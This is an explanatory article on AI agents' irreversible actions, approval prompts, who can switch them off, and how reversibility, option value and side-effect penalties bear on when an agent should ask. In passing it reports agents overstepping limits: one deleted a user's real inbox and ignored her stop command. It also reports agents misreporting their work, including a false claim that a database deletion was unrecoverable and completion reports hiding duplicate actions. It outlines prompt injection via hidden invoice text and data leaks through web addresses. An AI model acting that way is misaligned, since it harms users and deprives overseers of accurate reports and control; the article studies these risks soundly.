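# Irreversible Actions by AI Agents and Approval Rules That Users Cannot Switch Off

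## AI agents, approval prompts and the people who set them

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by using tools such as a browser, a file system or a payment service. It can delete a folder, pay a bill or publish a post, whereas a chatbot answers with text. Some of an agent's actions are irreversible, meaning that nobody available can restore the earlier state in time and without unreasonable expense or effort. Many products therefore make the agent stop before certain actions until a person approves them. Some of these products let the user turn off the approval step, while others have no such setting and require approval every time, even for the hundredth payment.

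The office manager of a six-person joinery workshop might ask the firm's AI agent, in one message, to clear old files off the shared drive, pay the timber merchant's invoice, and post the new opening hours on the workshop's public page. Each of these routine jobs can go wrong in a way that is hard to reverse. The old files may include the only drawings of a staircase still under guarantee. The invoice may carry a stranger's bank details, and customers may read the wrong hours before anyone corrects them.

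### From request to action

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, use the word "agent" for systems that combine a large language model, which produces text, with other components that call and execute external tools. The division of labour matters, because the model alone changes nothing outside the conversation. In the words of Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers from the company that makes the Claude models, the model "never runs anything on its own". At the workshop, the work goes round in a loop:

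1. The agent's software sends the model the office manager's message and a list of tools, with the form of input that each tool accepts.
2. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its inputs: the payment tool, say, with a sum and an account number.
3. The software carries out the request, here by instructing the bank.
4. The software sends the model the result, together with the conversation so far.
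5. The model either makes another tool call, which starts the cycle again, or gives its final answer.

An approval requirement is a rule that an agent must not take a given action until a person agrees to it. The software running the agent holds the tool call, shows the person a prompt, and runs the operation only if the person approves. If the person refuses, the software can send the model the refusal and the person's reason, and the model can look for another way to finish the job.

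In Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, a typical approval prompt contains a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command and a list of possible answers. Anthropic's example has four: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands of this form; yes, and switch to a mode in which a second model reviews commands; and no. A user who chooses the second answer gives standing permission for all future commands of that form, and one who chooses the third hands later decisions to the other model.

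Even approval of a single action can permit more than the person intended. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a university lecture for programmers, therefore ties each approval to one exact effect, such as "Pay €2,380 to this account today", and never to a goal, such as "Pay the timber merchant". The office manager can check the exact payment against the paper invoice. In the lecture's sample code, an approval expires after 15 minutes, and just before acting the software checks that nothing the person reviewed has changed. If the account number has changed, the approval is no longer valid and the software has to prepare a new request.

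Permission rules differ from telling the model to be careful. The office manager could write "ask me before you pay anything", and the model might well comply, but nothing would stop the payment if it did not. Anthropic explains that Claude Code's software enforces its permission rules, whereas instructions in a prompt only shape what the model tries to do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

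If the workshop's agent runs at night, nobody is at the screen to ask. A developer who builds such a system has to build the approval step too, and decide what happens when no answer comes. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, from the cloud company Amazon Web Services, advises developers to set a time limit, after which the request goes to a second reviewer or the software falls back on a safe default. The UT Austin lecture bluntly advises never treating an operator's absence as agreement.

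Two hazards shape the design of approval prompts. Prompt injection is text that an attacker plants in a web page, email or file and that an agent mistakes for instructions. The agent can make this mistake because the model receives a file's contents in the same conversation as the user's request. For example, an invoice could contain white text on a white page with instructions to pay a different account. Approval fatigue occurs when users get so many approval requests that they pay less attention to them and eventually, according to *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), click approve reflexively.

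### Who can change the rule

Any of four parties may determine whether the workshop's agent stops before it pays. The provider is the company that supplies the agent or the model. The developer builds a product on it, in this case an office assistant for small firms. The administrator, here the workshop's owner, sets rules for an organisation. The user, here the office manager, gives the agent the task. In the smallest firms, one person is both administrator and user.

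Providers make similar distinctions when they describe whose instructions a model should follow. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* distinguishes Anthropic itself, the "operators" who build on its interface, and end users. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "Chain of Command" for deciding which instructions apply. When an employer provides the agent, its administrator is a fourth party. *PegasusAI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a different party fills each of these four roles. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI supply the coding agents. The Studio team builds them into a web gateway for large scientific computations and adds approval controls for actions that change something. An institution that runs the gateway can disable or replace any agent, and a scientist gives the task.

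A manual's description of a prompt as "not configurable" is incomplete unless it specifies who cannot configure it. In Kiro, a programming tool from Amazon, an administrator's "ask" rule forces a prompt even where the user has written "allow". Administrators can tighten a user's choices but cannot loosen them. An employee who runs into an outright block sees a message that her organisation manages the restriction and that her own settings cannot override it. The rule is a few lines in a file, kept in a folder that only an administrator account can change. A sole trader with the administrator password to her own laptop can therefore edit the rule herself, with only minor inconvenience.

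Other products show the administrator's choice in the menu. In Snowflake's *Managed settings*, the option to skip approvals stays visible but is disabled and labeled "Blocked by your organization". Developers can also make a prompt mandatory. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the maker of an add-on tool for Claude Code can mark it so that the prompt appears even when the user has a rule allowing that tool. Sometimes the provider sets the rule, as seems to be the case in ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode. Michael and Roesner tested that mode in May and June 2026 and found no way to switch approval off or grant it in advance.

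### Four kinds of rule

For the timber merchant's invoice, the developer of the workshop's assistant could make the agent ask for approval by default and let the user give it standing permission later. Anthropic sells a similar product on these terms. According to Anthropic's *Small Business*, nothing "sends, posts, or pays" until the owner agrees, and an owner who has come to trust a workflow can let it run on its own schedule. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude for Small Business*, describes the owner approving a plan first, rather than each action, or letting the work run from end to end when ready.

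A fixed approval is an approval requirement that the user cannot switch off. On the first day, the office manager might not notice that an approval is fixed, because a prompt that is only on by default can have the same wording. She finds out in the second month, when she looks for a setting to turn the prompt off and there isn't one.

A prohibition is stricter than an approval rule because the agent never takes the action, even if the user approves. The agent may still read the invoice and fill in the details, but the office manager has to log in to the bank and make the payment herself. A "never" rule that she sets in her own preferences is not a prohibition in this sense, because she can remove it.

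The remaining possibility is an automated reviewer, a second model that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe the one OpenAI built for Codex, its programming agent. Codex works inside a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer where it may act freely. When it requests an action outside the sandbox, a separate agent assesses the request, considering the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact. If the reviewer refuses, it gives a reason, and Codex either finds a safer route or stops and asks the user. According to the paper, this changes who reviews the request but leaves Codex's limits as they were.

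Here is what the office manager would see on her screen under each rule, if the developer applied it to all three jobs.

| Rule | Old files | Invoice | Announcement | The same jobs next month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default the user may change | "Delete these 1,140 files?" Yes, no, or always allow | "Pay €2,380 to this account?" Yes, no, or always allow | The text of the post. Yes, no, or always allow | No question about any job she has always allowed |
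| Fixed approval | The same question. Yes or no | The same question. Yes or no | The same text. Yes or no | The same questions again |
| Prohibition | A list of files for her to delete by hand | The payment details, for her to enter at the bank | A draft for her to publish | The same list, details and draft to act on herself |
| Automated reviewer | A report that the files are gone, or a notice of a block | A receipt, or a notice of a block | A link to the post, or a notice of a block | Reports again, with a question only if the reviewer refers one to her |

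In practice, a developer is unlikely to treat the three jobs alike. AWS recommends sorting actions by their impact and how easily they can be reversed. The agent takes some actions on its own, takes others while keeping an operator informed, and waits for explicit approval before taking the rest. A gateway enforces these limits before the agent can act. A single product can also contain all four kinds of rule. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes a browser agent that lets users choose whether to approve actions themselves or leave them to an automatic review. Some actions need the user's explicit permission in every mode, and the agent may not take others at all.

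### Saying yes in advance

With a fixed approval rule, the office manager decides whether to pay this invoice and every later one, but she cannot approve payments in advance, for example by telling the agent in January to pay the timber merchant's bills up to €3,000 for the rest of the year. She also has to be available whenever the agent gets to a payment. A prohibition would stop her from having the agent pay at all, while a changeable default would let her approve payments either at the time or in advance.

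Yan studies the same choice from the user's side, asking what people gain and lose when they set permissions in advance through reusable rules instead of deciding on each action separately. The user picks "allow", "ask" or "never" for broad kinds of consequence, such as spending money, publishing information and deleting things. An office manager who picks "ask" for payments gets the same prompts as one whose software has a fixed approval rule, but she can change the setting later. The remaining question is when, if ever, a provider, developer or administrator is justified in choosing "ask" for her and removing the option to choose "allow".

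## What makes an action irreversible

The usual reason for making the office manager approve every payment is that she cannot take a payment back. Decades before AI agents existed, database engineers had to work out which operations cannot be undone, because a computer can fail halfway through a job and leave somebody to deal with the partly finished work.

In *The Transaction Concept*, Gray (1981) described a transaction as a group of steps that either all take effect or have no effect. If a bank's computer debits one account and fails before it credits the other, the system has to restore the first account. Some actions, such as writing to a temporary file, need no undoing. The system can undo "protected" actions, such as changing a database record, because it keeps a log of the old values. "Real" actions cannot be undone once they have happened, and Gray's examples are the operation of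 cash dispensers and airplane wings.

Gray's rule was that the system should list real actions and postpone them until the transaction commits, which means that everything else in it has succeeded. After that, the only remedy is another transaction, which Gray called a compensating transaction. For example, an employer that has underpaid somebody makes a second payment for the difference. Bookkeepers have long worked this way, leaving the wrong entry in the books and adding a correction.

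Postponing actions helps little when a job involves several organisations. In Gray's example, a travel agent books flights, a car and a hotel, and the customer then cancels the trip. The airline and the hotel consider their bookings complete, so the travel agent has to cancel each one separately. Gray suggested that if all else fails, the compensating transaction might just be a message asking a human for help.

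In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed a way for a database system to manage long transactions. A saga is a long transaction divided into shorter ones, with other work allowed to run between them. The system guarantees that either all the parts finish or it runs compensating transactions to amend what the completed parts did.

Correcting an action may not fully undo it. Microsoft's *Compensating transaction*, a guide for software developers, warns that a correction may not return the data to their original state. *Enterprise Integration Patterns*, a catalogue of software designs, gives the example of a letter sent in error, followed by a phone call asking the customer to ignore what they have already read.

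### Four classes of action

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, apply these database ideas to AI agents, and in particular to users who change their minds while an agent is working. They separate the agent's own context, which its software can always cut back to an earlier point, from the state of the outside world. Each action then falls into one of four classes according to its effect on the world:

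- **Idempotent:** the action changes nothing, as when the agent reads a file or fetches a web page.
- **Reversible:** an exact inverse exists. Deleting a newly created file undoes its creation.
- **Compensable:** no exact inverse exists, but a further action leads to an acceptable state. The agent can send a correction after an email, or cancel a ticket and lose the fee.
- **Irreversible:** no compensation exists, or its cost is prohibitive. The paper's examples are a settled financial transaction and the deletion of unique data without a backup.

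The name of the first class, "idempotent", is a little unfortunate. Programmers normally call an operation idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, and the paper's formula uses this definition. Deleting a file meets it because a second deletion changes nothing further, even though the first removes the file. The argument requires the stronger condition, which the paper also gives in words, that the action changes nothing at all.

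Suppose that the office manager tells the agent, halfway through an order, to use a different timber merchant. Some of the steps it has already taken may conflict with the new instruction. According to the paper's "irreversibility cost principle", the cost of dealing with a conflicting action *a* depends on its class:

- If *a* is idempotent, the cost is zero.
- If *a* is reversible, the cost is that of running its inverse, C(*a*⁻¹), which is usually small.
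- If *a* is compensable, the cost is C(comp(*a*)), which is greater than zero, and no algorithm can avoid it.
- If *a* is irreversible, the agent can no longer satisfy the new instruction in full.

Each case in the proof follows directly from the definitions, so the principle cannot help anyone decide which class a real action belongs to. Its practical use is in showing where improvements can come from. A more capable model cannot unsend an email or pull back a settled payment. According to Zhai and colleagues, the costs fall only if developers change the tools or leave irreversible steps until late in the work, which is close to what Gray did with cash dispensers.

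Zhai and colleagues also define a reversibility ratio, ρ, as the share of an agent's available tools that belong to the first two classes. If the workshop's agent has eight tools, and five of them only read or make exactly undoable changes, ρ is 5/8, or 0.625. They infer that a run of *n* steps will contain, on average, at least (1 − ρ)*n* actions that cannot be exactly undone. For the workshop that would be three steps in every eight, which seems far too high. The inference would hold if the agent used all its tools about equally often, but an agent may well read forty files before it makes one payment, so the ratio is better understood as a description of what the agent can do.

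In the paper's experiments the tools were simulated and came with their classes already attached. With real tools, somebody has to assign the classes.

### Sorting 536 real tools

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) attempts to classify 536 tools by how reversible their actions are. The tools come from 20 servers that use MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. The paper uses five levels, including one for recoveries that are possible but difficult. Each level describes what happens when an action succeeds as requested, so the levels don't cover malfunctioning tools.

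| Level | When it applies | Number of tools | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | 333 | Act |
| R1, restorable | The user can restore the earlier state exactly | 31 | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable state at a bounded cost | 18 | Ask, or stay within a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a human, an outside process or unbounded effort | 39 | Ask every time |
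| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the consequence or compensate for it | 115 | Never act autonomously |

R1 has three conditions: a complete record of the earlier state exists, the person or organisation the agent works for can restore that state without anyone else's intervention, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log might meet only the first condition.

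The level can also depend on a tool's arguments, the inputs the model supplies when it calls the tool. A general database tool can look up a price or wipe a table, depending on the command. Waghmare and Sufi start from the tool's broadest effect and lower the level only for inputs that match a narrowly defined safe form. A command that begins with SELECT, the usual word for a database query, does not automatically qualify, because it can call functions that change data. A tool the classifier doesn't recognise gets R4 unless a trusted label from its maker indicates another level. A company can lower some actions to R1 by saving a copy first, but if the copy fails, the original level applies. Saving a copy does not lower the level of an action that discloses information to outsiders.

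Under these labels, 115 of the 203 tools that change anything (57%) are irreversible in at least their broadest use. But the labels are drafts written with AI assistance, and the two checks on them give reason for caution.

Waghmare and Sufi first checked their labels against the tool makers' own. MCP lets makers mark a tool as, for example, read-only or destructive, and the researchers translated these marks into their own levels for the 481 tools where they could. The two sets disagreed on 118 tools, though neither is a reliable standard for judging the other. The makers' marks implied the stricter level for 85 of these tools and the more lenient one for 33. Some disagreement was inevitable because no combination of marks translates into "compensable". More worryingly, makers had marked ten tools as read-only that the researchers' list puts at R4. If an agent asked for approval for tools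 at R2 or above, switching from the researchers' labels to the makers' would remove the prompt for 20 tools and add one for 41.

For the second check, Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148. The ratings matched the draft labels in 75 cases, were higher in 67 and lower in six. This is weak evidence even of one person's opinion, because for 139 of the tools Sufi approved, in batches, ratings that an AI had proposed. Still, of the 31 tools labelled R1 in the draft, the review kept only one at R1 and moved 15 to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. Exact undo looks less common once a reviewer considers who would have to carry it out and who has already seen the change.

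Waghmare and Sufi then tested whether the levels would make a better approval rule than a simple one that asks before every change. They worked out where each rule would have stopped the agent in 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, on two public sets of test tasks. In 29 runs, an attack had succeeded and they could identify the action responsible. Their guard would have asked before all 29 actions, the read/write rule before 18, and a rule based on severity before nine.

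The guard's whole advantage over the read/write rule comes from assuming that visiting a web page can leak data. The address an agent requests can carry information to whoever runs the site. When the researchers treated web visits as ordinary reading, their guard caught 18, the same number as the read/write rule. The guard didn't reduce interruptions either. In 1,209 runs without an attack, it would have asked users 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the simpler rule. Of the 770 attack-free runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a prompt.

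### Deleting, paying and posting

The same button click can be reversible in one office and irreversible in another, because circumstances determine whether anyone can restore the earlier state in time and without unacceptable effort or expense.

Deletion is the clearest case. In July 2025 an agent made by Replit, a programming platform, deleted a database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. According to IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026), the agent told him that it could not be restored. The agent was wrong, because saved "checkpoints" made it possible to reverse the deletion. An agent's claim about whether it can undo something is therefore poor evidence, at least when it hasn't looked up the answer. Replit later made its agent look this up.

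Whether the joinery workshop can recover its 1,140 old files depends on the shared drive. Many storage services use soft delete, which hides a file at once but keeps it recoverable for a set period. If that period is 30 days, the office manager can restore the staircase drawings until it ends, after which nobody can. If only the owner can open the backups and he is out of reach, she cannot use them to restore the files before Monday's site visit. A backup also offers little protection if the agent has permission to delete it.

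Restoring a backup can also erase later work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, added a later change to a different paragraph, and then restored the original file. This erased the later change in all four test files. A method that compared the versions and removed only the agent's edit preserved the later change. When both changes affected the same line, that method left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. A backup is most useful in the first few minutes, before colleagues have built on the mistake.

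Their browser experiments show the same thing on a smaller scale. They typed text into web forms without saving it, closed the tab and reopened it. Text in a plain box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a rich-text editor came back in none of them, so no single label for "close tab" is correct in every case.

Whether a payment can be reversed depends largely on the payment system. A customer who pays by card can dispute the charge, and the bank that issued the card may reverse it under the card scheme's rules if the customer complains in time. Once a bank transfer has arrived, the sender's bank can usually do little more than ask for the money back. A payment in a cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin involves no bank, so only the person who controls the receiving address can return the money. Devvret Rishi of Rubrik, a company that sells a "rewind" tool for agents'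 changes, told IT Brew that bank transfers and other actions outside a company's own systems are harder to undo.

The payee matters too, perhaps more than the system. If the agent pays the timber merchant twice, a phone call will probably get the second payment back. If hidden text on the invoice has redirected the €2,380 to a thief, the money is likely gone, even though the agent used the same tool and kind of transfer. This may explain why the classifications differ. Zhai and colleagues give a settled payment as an example of an irreversible action, while Enterprise Integration Patterns treats a reversed bank payment as ordinary compensation, which restores the balance but leaves both transfers on the statement. Software can check the sum and the account number, but it can't determine whether the account holder would return the money. Unless there is some other reason to trust the payee,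 it has to treat the payment as irreversible.

The office manager can quickly delete the post announcing the new opening hours, but she cannot make customers who have seen it forget it. Zhai and colleagues would probably call the post compensable. They classify a sent email that way because a correction can follow it. Waghmare and Sufi assign R4 to any intended delivery of content to outsiders, even when the sender can delete the message.

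For opening hours, the first view seems more accurate. A correction will reach most of the people who were misled, though a few will make a wasted trip. If the post accidentally included a customer's address and alarm code, a correction would be useless. Both posts use the same tool, so software that tried to distinguish them would have to understand the text and judge what readers might do with it. Putting all posts at R4 avoids that judgement but produces many prompts about trivial ones.

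Even this rule is unclear in some cases. For example, changing a calendar entry may send a notice to everyone invited, which gives outsiders information as a side effect. Waghmare and Sufi classify such actions by the calendar change alone, ignoring the notice, but acknowledge that the boundary needs clearer guidance.

### Irreversible does not mean harmful

Whether an action can be undone does not determine how much harm it does. A message reading "Thanks, see you Thursday" cannot be unsent, but hardly anyone would want to approve it twice. If an agent switches off an online shop's checkout on the busiest Saturday of the year, changing one setting turns it back on, but the shop may have lost a month's profit by the time somebody finds that setting.

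The word "irreversible" is useful only if it applies to a stated thing, such as a file, a balance or a reader's knowledge, and if a separate measure covers the losses that build up before the repair. The customers lost during the outage belong under that separate measure. If such losses made an action irreversible, every action would be, since nobody gets the time back. Waghmare and Sufi say that reversibility is no substitute for severity, but their own scale does not keep the two entirely apart, because R3 covers changes to access and availability as a category, including some that may be easy to reverse.

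*POLAR* (2026) shows the limits of a pure reversibility score. The system rejects an agent's tool call when the score is too low. An action with an exact inverse gets its full weight *w*. A compensable action gets *w*(1 − *l*), where *l* is the loss that remains after compensation. If *w* is 1, cancelling a booking at a loss of 0.1 scores 0.9. An action with any external side effect scores zero, however small the effect, so a thank-you note and a leaked client list could get the same score. An approval rule based on the score alone would require the user's approval for the note but not for an action that takes down the checkout.

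### How small steps add up

A rule that examines each action separately can also miss damage caused by several actions together. Suppose the workshop's agent moves some old drawings to the bin, where anyone can recover them for a month. A week later the drive is full, and the agent empties the bin to make room, which permanently deletes the drawings. The rule could miss this because moving the files was reversible and emptying a bin looks like routine cleanup.

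Disclosure can happen in the same way. Reading the customer list changes nothing, and neither, normally, does fetching a web page. But if the agent reads the list and then puts part of it into the address of a page it requests, it has sent that data to whoever runs the site. The guard that Waghmare and Sufi tested therefore tracks the session. Once the agent has read any data, the guard treats each action that could send information out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list.

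A mistake can also become irreversible when somebody relies on it before anyone corrects it. Gray described this problem in databases. If a second transaction uses the results of a first and commits, the first can no longer be undone, because that would require undoing the second. At the workshop, an agent might copy the wrong timber price into a spreadsheet, and the owner might base a quotation on it that a customer signs. The office manager can correct the spreadsheet in seconds, but the contract remains in force. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that one early irreversible action can limit every correction available later.

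*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines a recorded run in which an agent, logged in to a chat system as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner". The agent sent a message to the wrong recipient and carried on believing it had arrived, and the run never stopped for a check. The renaming alone would be easy to reverse. The study focuses on how a false belief can survive in the agent's memory, pass to another agent and lead to a change in an outside system that restoring a saved checkpoint cannot undo.

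The number of actions also matters. ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* explains how an agent came to delete the email of Summer Yue, the safety researcher at Meta. She had tried the agent on a dummy inbox, but her real one was so large that the agent lost her instruction to confirm first, and she had to switch off her computer to stop it. Losing one old email is seldom serious, but losing thousands at machine speed is, and a rule that judged each deletion by its own importance might have allowed them all.

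### How often agents act irreversibly

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) gives the best-known estimate. It reported that only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is about 8,000 calls in a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, which developers use to build products on Claude. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the data themselves, so they had Claude classify each call from its context.

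That example shows how much the figure depends on the definition. Waghmare and Sufi classify an email to a customer as R4, but Zhai and colleagues classify it as compensable, so their definition would presumably give a lower share. The method could also overcount or undercount irreversible actions. Claude could not always tell whether a call was real or part of a simulation, which would make the share of real irreversible actions hard to estimate. Because the researchers could not link the calls into sessions, they could not count harm that builds up over several steps, such as moving drawings to a bin and emptying it later.

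Even if accurate, the 0.8% figure is a poor measure of total harm because it is a share of calls. If the workshop's agent opens 124 files and emails to check an invoice and then makes one payment, only 0.8% of its calls are irreversible, but that payment can lose the workshop €2,380. Jobs with many small steps, such as editing code, also contribute more calls to the sample than jobs that finish quickly. Anthropic acknowledges this and cautions that a single error can have significant consequences even where risky actions are rare.

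Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where programmers routinely keep earlier versions of their files. Finance, sales and customer service each accounted for no more than a few percent. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) classified 177,000 publicly available tools for agents and gives a rough idea of what users install. Tools that only gather information made up about half of the collection but less than a third of downloads. Downloads don't measure how often a tool is used, and many tools that act on the world do nothing drastic. Still, an agent that pays suppliers and answers customers would probably make irreversible calls far more often than one that edits code.

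## The value of keeping options open

An irreversible action has a disadvantage beyond its immediate effects, because nobody can use what they learn later to change the decision. If the workshop's agent deletes the old drawings in March, the workshop won't have them when a customer calls about the staircase in May. Economists use the term "option value" for the value of being able to wait for such information. In the 1970s they worked out how to calculate it for decisions about forests and roads, and much the same arithmetic can be used to decide when an agent should stop and ask.

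### What waiting is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop wild land before anyone knows how much people will come to value it untouched. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, examined a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. In both cases, only development is irreversible. A government that keeps the forest can still build the road in ten years.

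Deciding whether to delete the workshop's archive is a smaller version of the problem. Suppose that deleting it now saves €300 in storage fees, but there is a 10% chance that somebody will need the files, and losing them would then cost €2,000. On average, deleting now is worth €300 − 0.1 × €2,000 = €100. Keeping the archive forever saves nothing, so deletion looks like the better choice.

But the owner can also wait a few months until the last guarantee expires, when he will know whether anybody needs the drawings. Waiting costs €30 in storage, so deleting the files then saves only €270. In return, he deletes them only if nobody needs them, and there is a 90% chance of that. Waiting is therefore worth 0.9 × 270 = €243, or €143 more than deleting now.

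The gain comes entirely from the news. If the owner waited, learned nothing and deleted the files anyway, he would end up with 270 − 200 = €70 on average, so the news is worth 243 − 70 = €173, while the delay costs him €30. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1980) gives the general rule that an investor should make an irreversible investment only when deferring it costs more than the expected value of the information from waiting.

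Henry's result explains why people easily get this wrong. Someone who replaces each uncertain quantity with its average will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't mind taking risks. The owner would make this mistake if he stopped at the first calculation, saw a positive €100 and told the agent to go ahead.

Waiting can be better than immediate deletion even if the owner often fails to discover that he will need the files and deletes them anyway. It is better as long as waiting reveals the need in more than about 17% of the cases where there is one.

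The argument depends on the action being largely irreversible and on being able to delay it while learning more. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, identified both conditions in most business investment. The argument is less certain when the choice is how much to do rather than whether to do it. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* found that the case for holding back applies more widely than economists had generally recognised, but fails when people are very reluctant to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another. The simple version of the argument is enough for a yes-or-no decision about deleting a folder.

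### When one question pays for itself

An approval request briefly pauses an action so that a person can provide relevant information. Often that information already exists. For example, a timber merchant's real account number may be printed on last month's paper invoice, but it is uncertain whether the office manager will compare it with the number on the payment awaiting approval.

Whether the request is worthwhile depends on four quantities:

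- *p*, the probability that the action is a mistake;
- *d*, the probability that the person notices the mistake and refuses;
- *L*, the loss that a refusal would avoid;
- *c*, the cost of asking.

If the agent goes ahead without asking, the expected loss is *pL*. If it asks, the workshop pays *c* every time and still suffers the mistakes that the office manager misses, which cost *p*(1 − *d*)*L* on average. Subtracting one from the other shows that asking pays when

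*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a workshop pays large deposits on machinery, and one payment in a thousand is wrong and loses €5,000. The office manager takes a minute to read each request, which costs €0.50 at €30 an hour. Whether this check saves money depends on how carefully she reads.

| Share of mistakes she catches | Average loss avoided per request | Result after the €0.50 cost |
|---|---|---|
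| 90% | €4.50 | €4.00 gained |
| 13.6% | €0.68 | €0.18 gained |
| 5% | €0.25 | €0.25 lost |

The prompt breaks even at a detection rate of 10%. Below that rate, the workshop would do better to let the agent pay without asking and accept the occasional loss, unless it could find a better check. The payment is equally irreversible in the top and bottom rows, so irreversibility alone doesn't make a prompt worthwhile.

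Irreversibility raises *L*. If the office manager can fully undo a mistake when she finds it later, refusing it beforehand saves her only the trouble of undoing it. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes this point about agents that ask for help whenever their estimated risk of failure passes a threshold. Two runs can have the same risk of failure even if one might open the wrong file, which is easy to put right, and the other might email the wrong person, which may not be. The paper instead proposes comparing the expected outcome if somebody steps in with the expected outcome if the agent carries on.

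The simple formula leaves out at least two costs. The first is that the office manager may refuse a correct payment. If she does this once in a hundred requests, and each refusal costs €20 to sort out, every request costs about €0.20 more on average, which is just enough to turn the small gain in the middle row into a loss. The second is approval fatigue. If prompts about thank-you notes and folder names lower her detection rate on payments from 90% to 5%, each payment request is worth €4.25 less. Nobody would notice this loss by judging the thank-you prompts one at a time, since each takes only a few seconds.

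*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) divides the downsides further, with separate terms for interrupting someone, asking them a question, carrying out or rolling back a wrong action, and loss of privacy. The paper traces this approach to older "mixed-initiative" interfaces, in which software chose between acting, asking and doing nothing by comparing their expected benefits. It adds that, whatever the calculation shows, an agent that does not know whether it has authority for an outside action may ask but may not act. This seems right, because even a 99.9% chance that the office manager would have agreed to a payment does not mean that she agreed.

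An agent can sometimes get information more easily by looking for it than by asking a person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) compared ways of rationing a person's attention, including a case study in which agents had to choose suppliers. Agents under an "Always Ask" policy made no searches of their own, while those under the three other policies made between 74 and 160. The study concerns requests for missing information rather than approvals, but the lesson also applies to the timber merchant's invoice, where the agent can check the account number against last year's payments before asking anyone.

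In practice, many developers use a blunter rule. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an agent ask a person if its chance of success is too low, if the cost exceeds its spending limit, or if the action is irreversible. The last condition applies however unlikely the harm is. A thank-you email would need approval even if bad wording caused €5 of damage only once in a thousand emails, and a reviewer who caught 90% of those errors would save an average of less than half a cent per email.

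The blunt rule has one real advantage, which is that nobody has to estimate *p*. An agent's own estimate could be badly wrong, and some evidence on current models is discouraging. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) tested what agents do when a tool call fails and it is unclear whether the action went through. In the runs with such a fault, Claude Opus 5.5 in its ordinary setup left a duplicate action 23% of the time, and GPT-6 Sol 20%. The agents were no more careful with irreversible actions, such as sending an email, than with others. In another of the study's experiments, the agent reported the job as completed in 90% of the 1,279 runs that produced at least one duplicate. An office manager who relied on the final report would have had no reason to look for a second payment.

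### Penalties for closing off options

Before language models could use tools, AI safety researchers studied a related problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A designer who rewards a robot for carrying a box across a room may forget to penalize it for breaking a vase in the way, and the robot then has no reason to avoid the vase. Designers can't list everything the robot shouldn't break, so the researchers looked for a general penalty for losing options.

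Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract such a penalty from the reward at every step. The agent compares the current state of its world with a baseline, usually the state that would exist if it had done nothing. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all possible states:

*d* = (1/|*S*|) × Σ max(*R*(baseline; *s*) − *R*(current; *s*), 0).

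Here *S* is the set of possible states, and *R*(*x*; *s*) measures how easily the agent can get from *x* to state *s*, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1. If a world has ten states, and an action permanently cuts off two that the agent could still have reached if it had done nothing, the penalty is 0.2. A multiplier β determines how much reward the agent will give up to avoid the penalty.

In one experiment, a box blocks an agent's way to a goal on a small grid. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it is stuck permanently. A slightly longer route pushes it to the side, where the agent can still move it. An agent with no penalty took the shortest route. So did an agent with a cruder penalty that only checked whether it could restore the exact baseline, because neither route allowed that and both got the maximum penalty. An agent with the relative reachability penalty took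 the longer route.

Choosing the baseline is difficult. When the baseline was the starting state, an agent in a sushi restaurant took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer eating it, since eating is irreversible. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, an agent earned its reward by saving a vase from the end of a belt, then put the vase back on because it would have broken in that world. Krakovna and colleagues avoided both results by comparing each action only with doing nothing at that step. But the exact method requires calculating how reachable every state is from every other state, which is manageable on a small grid but impossible in an office.

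Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra goals that it is not asked to pursue. Before each action *a* in state *s*, the agent works out how much the action would change its ability to achieve each of them, compared with doing nothing (∅):

penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|.

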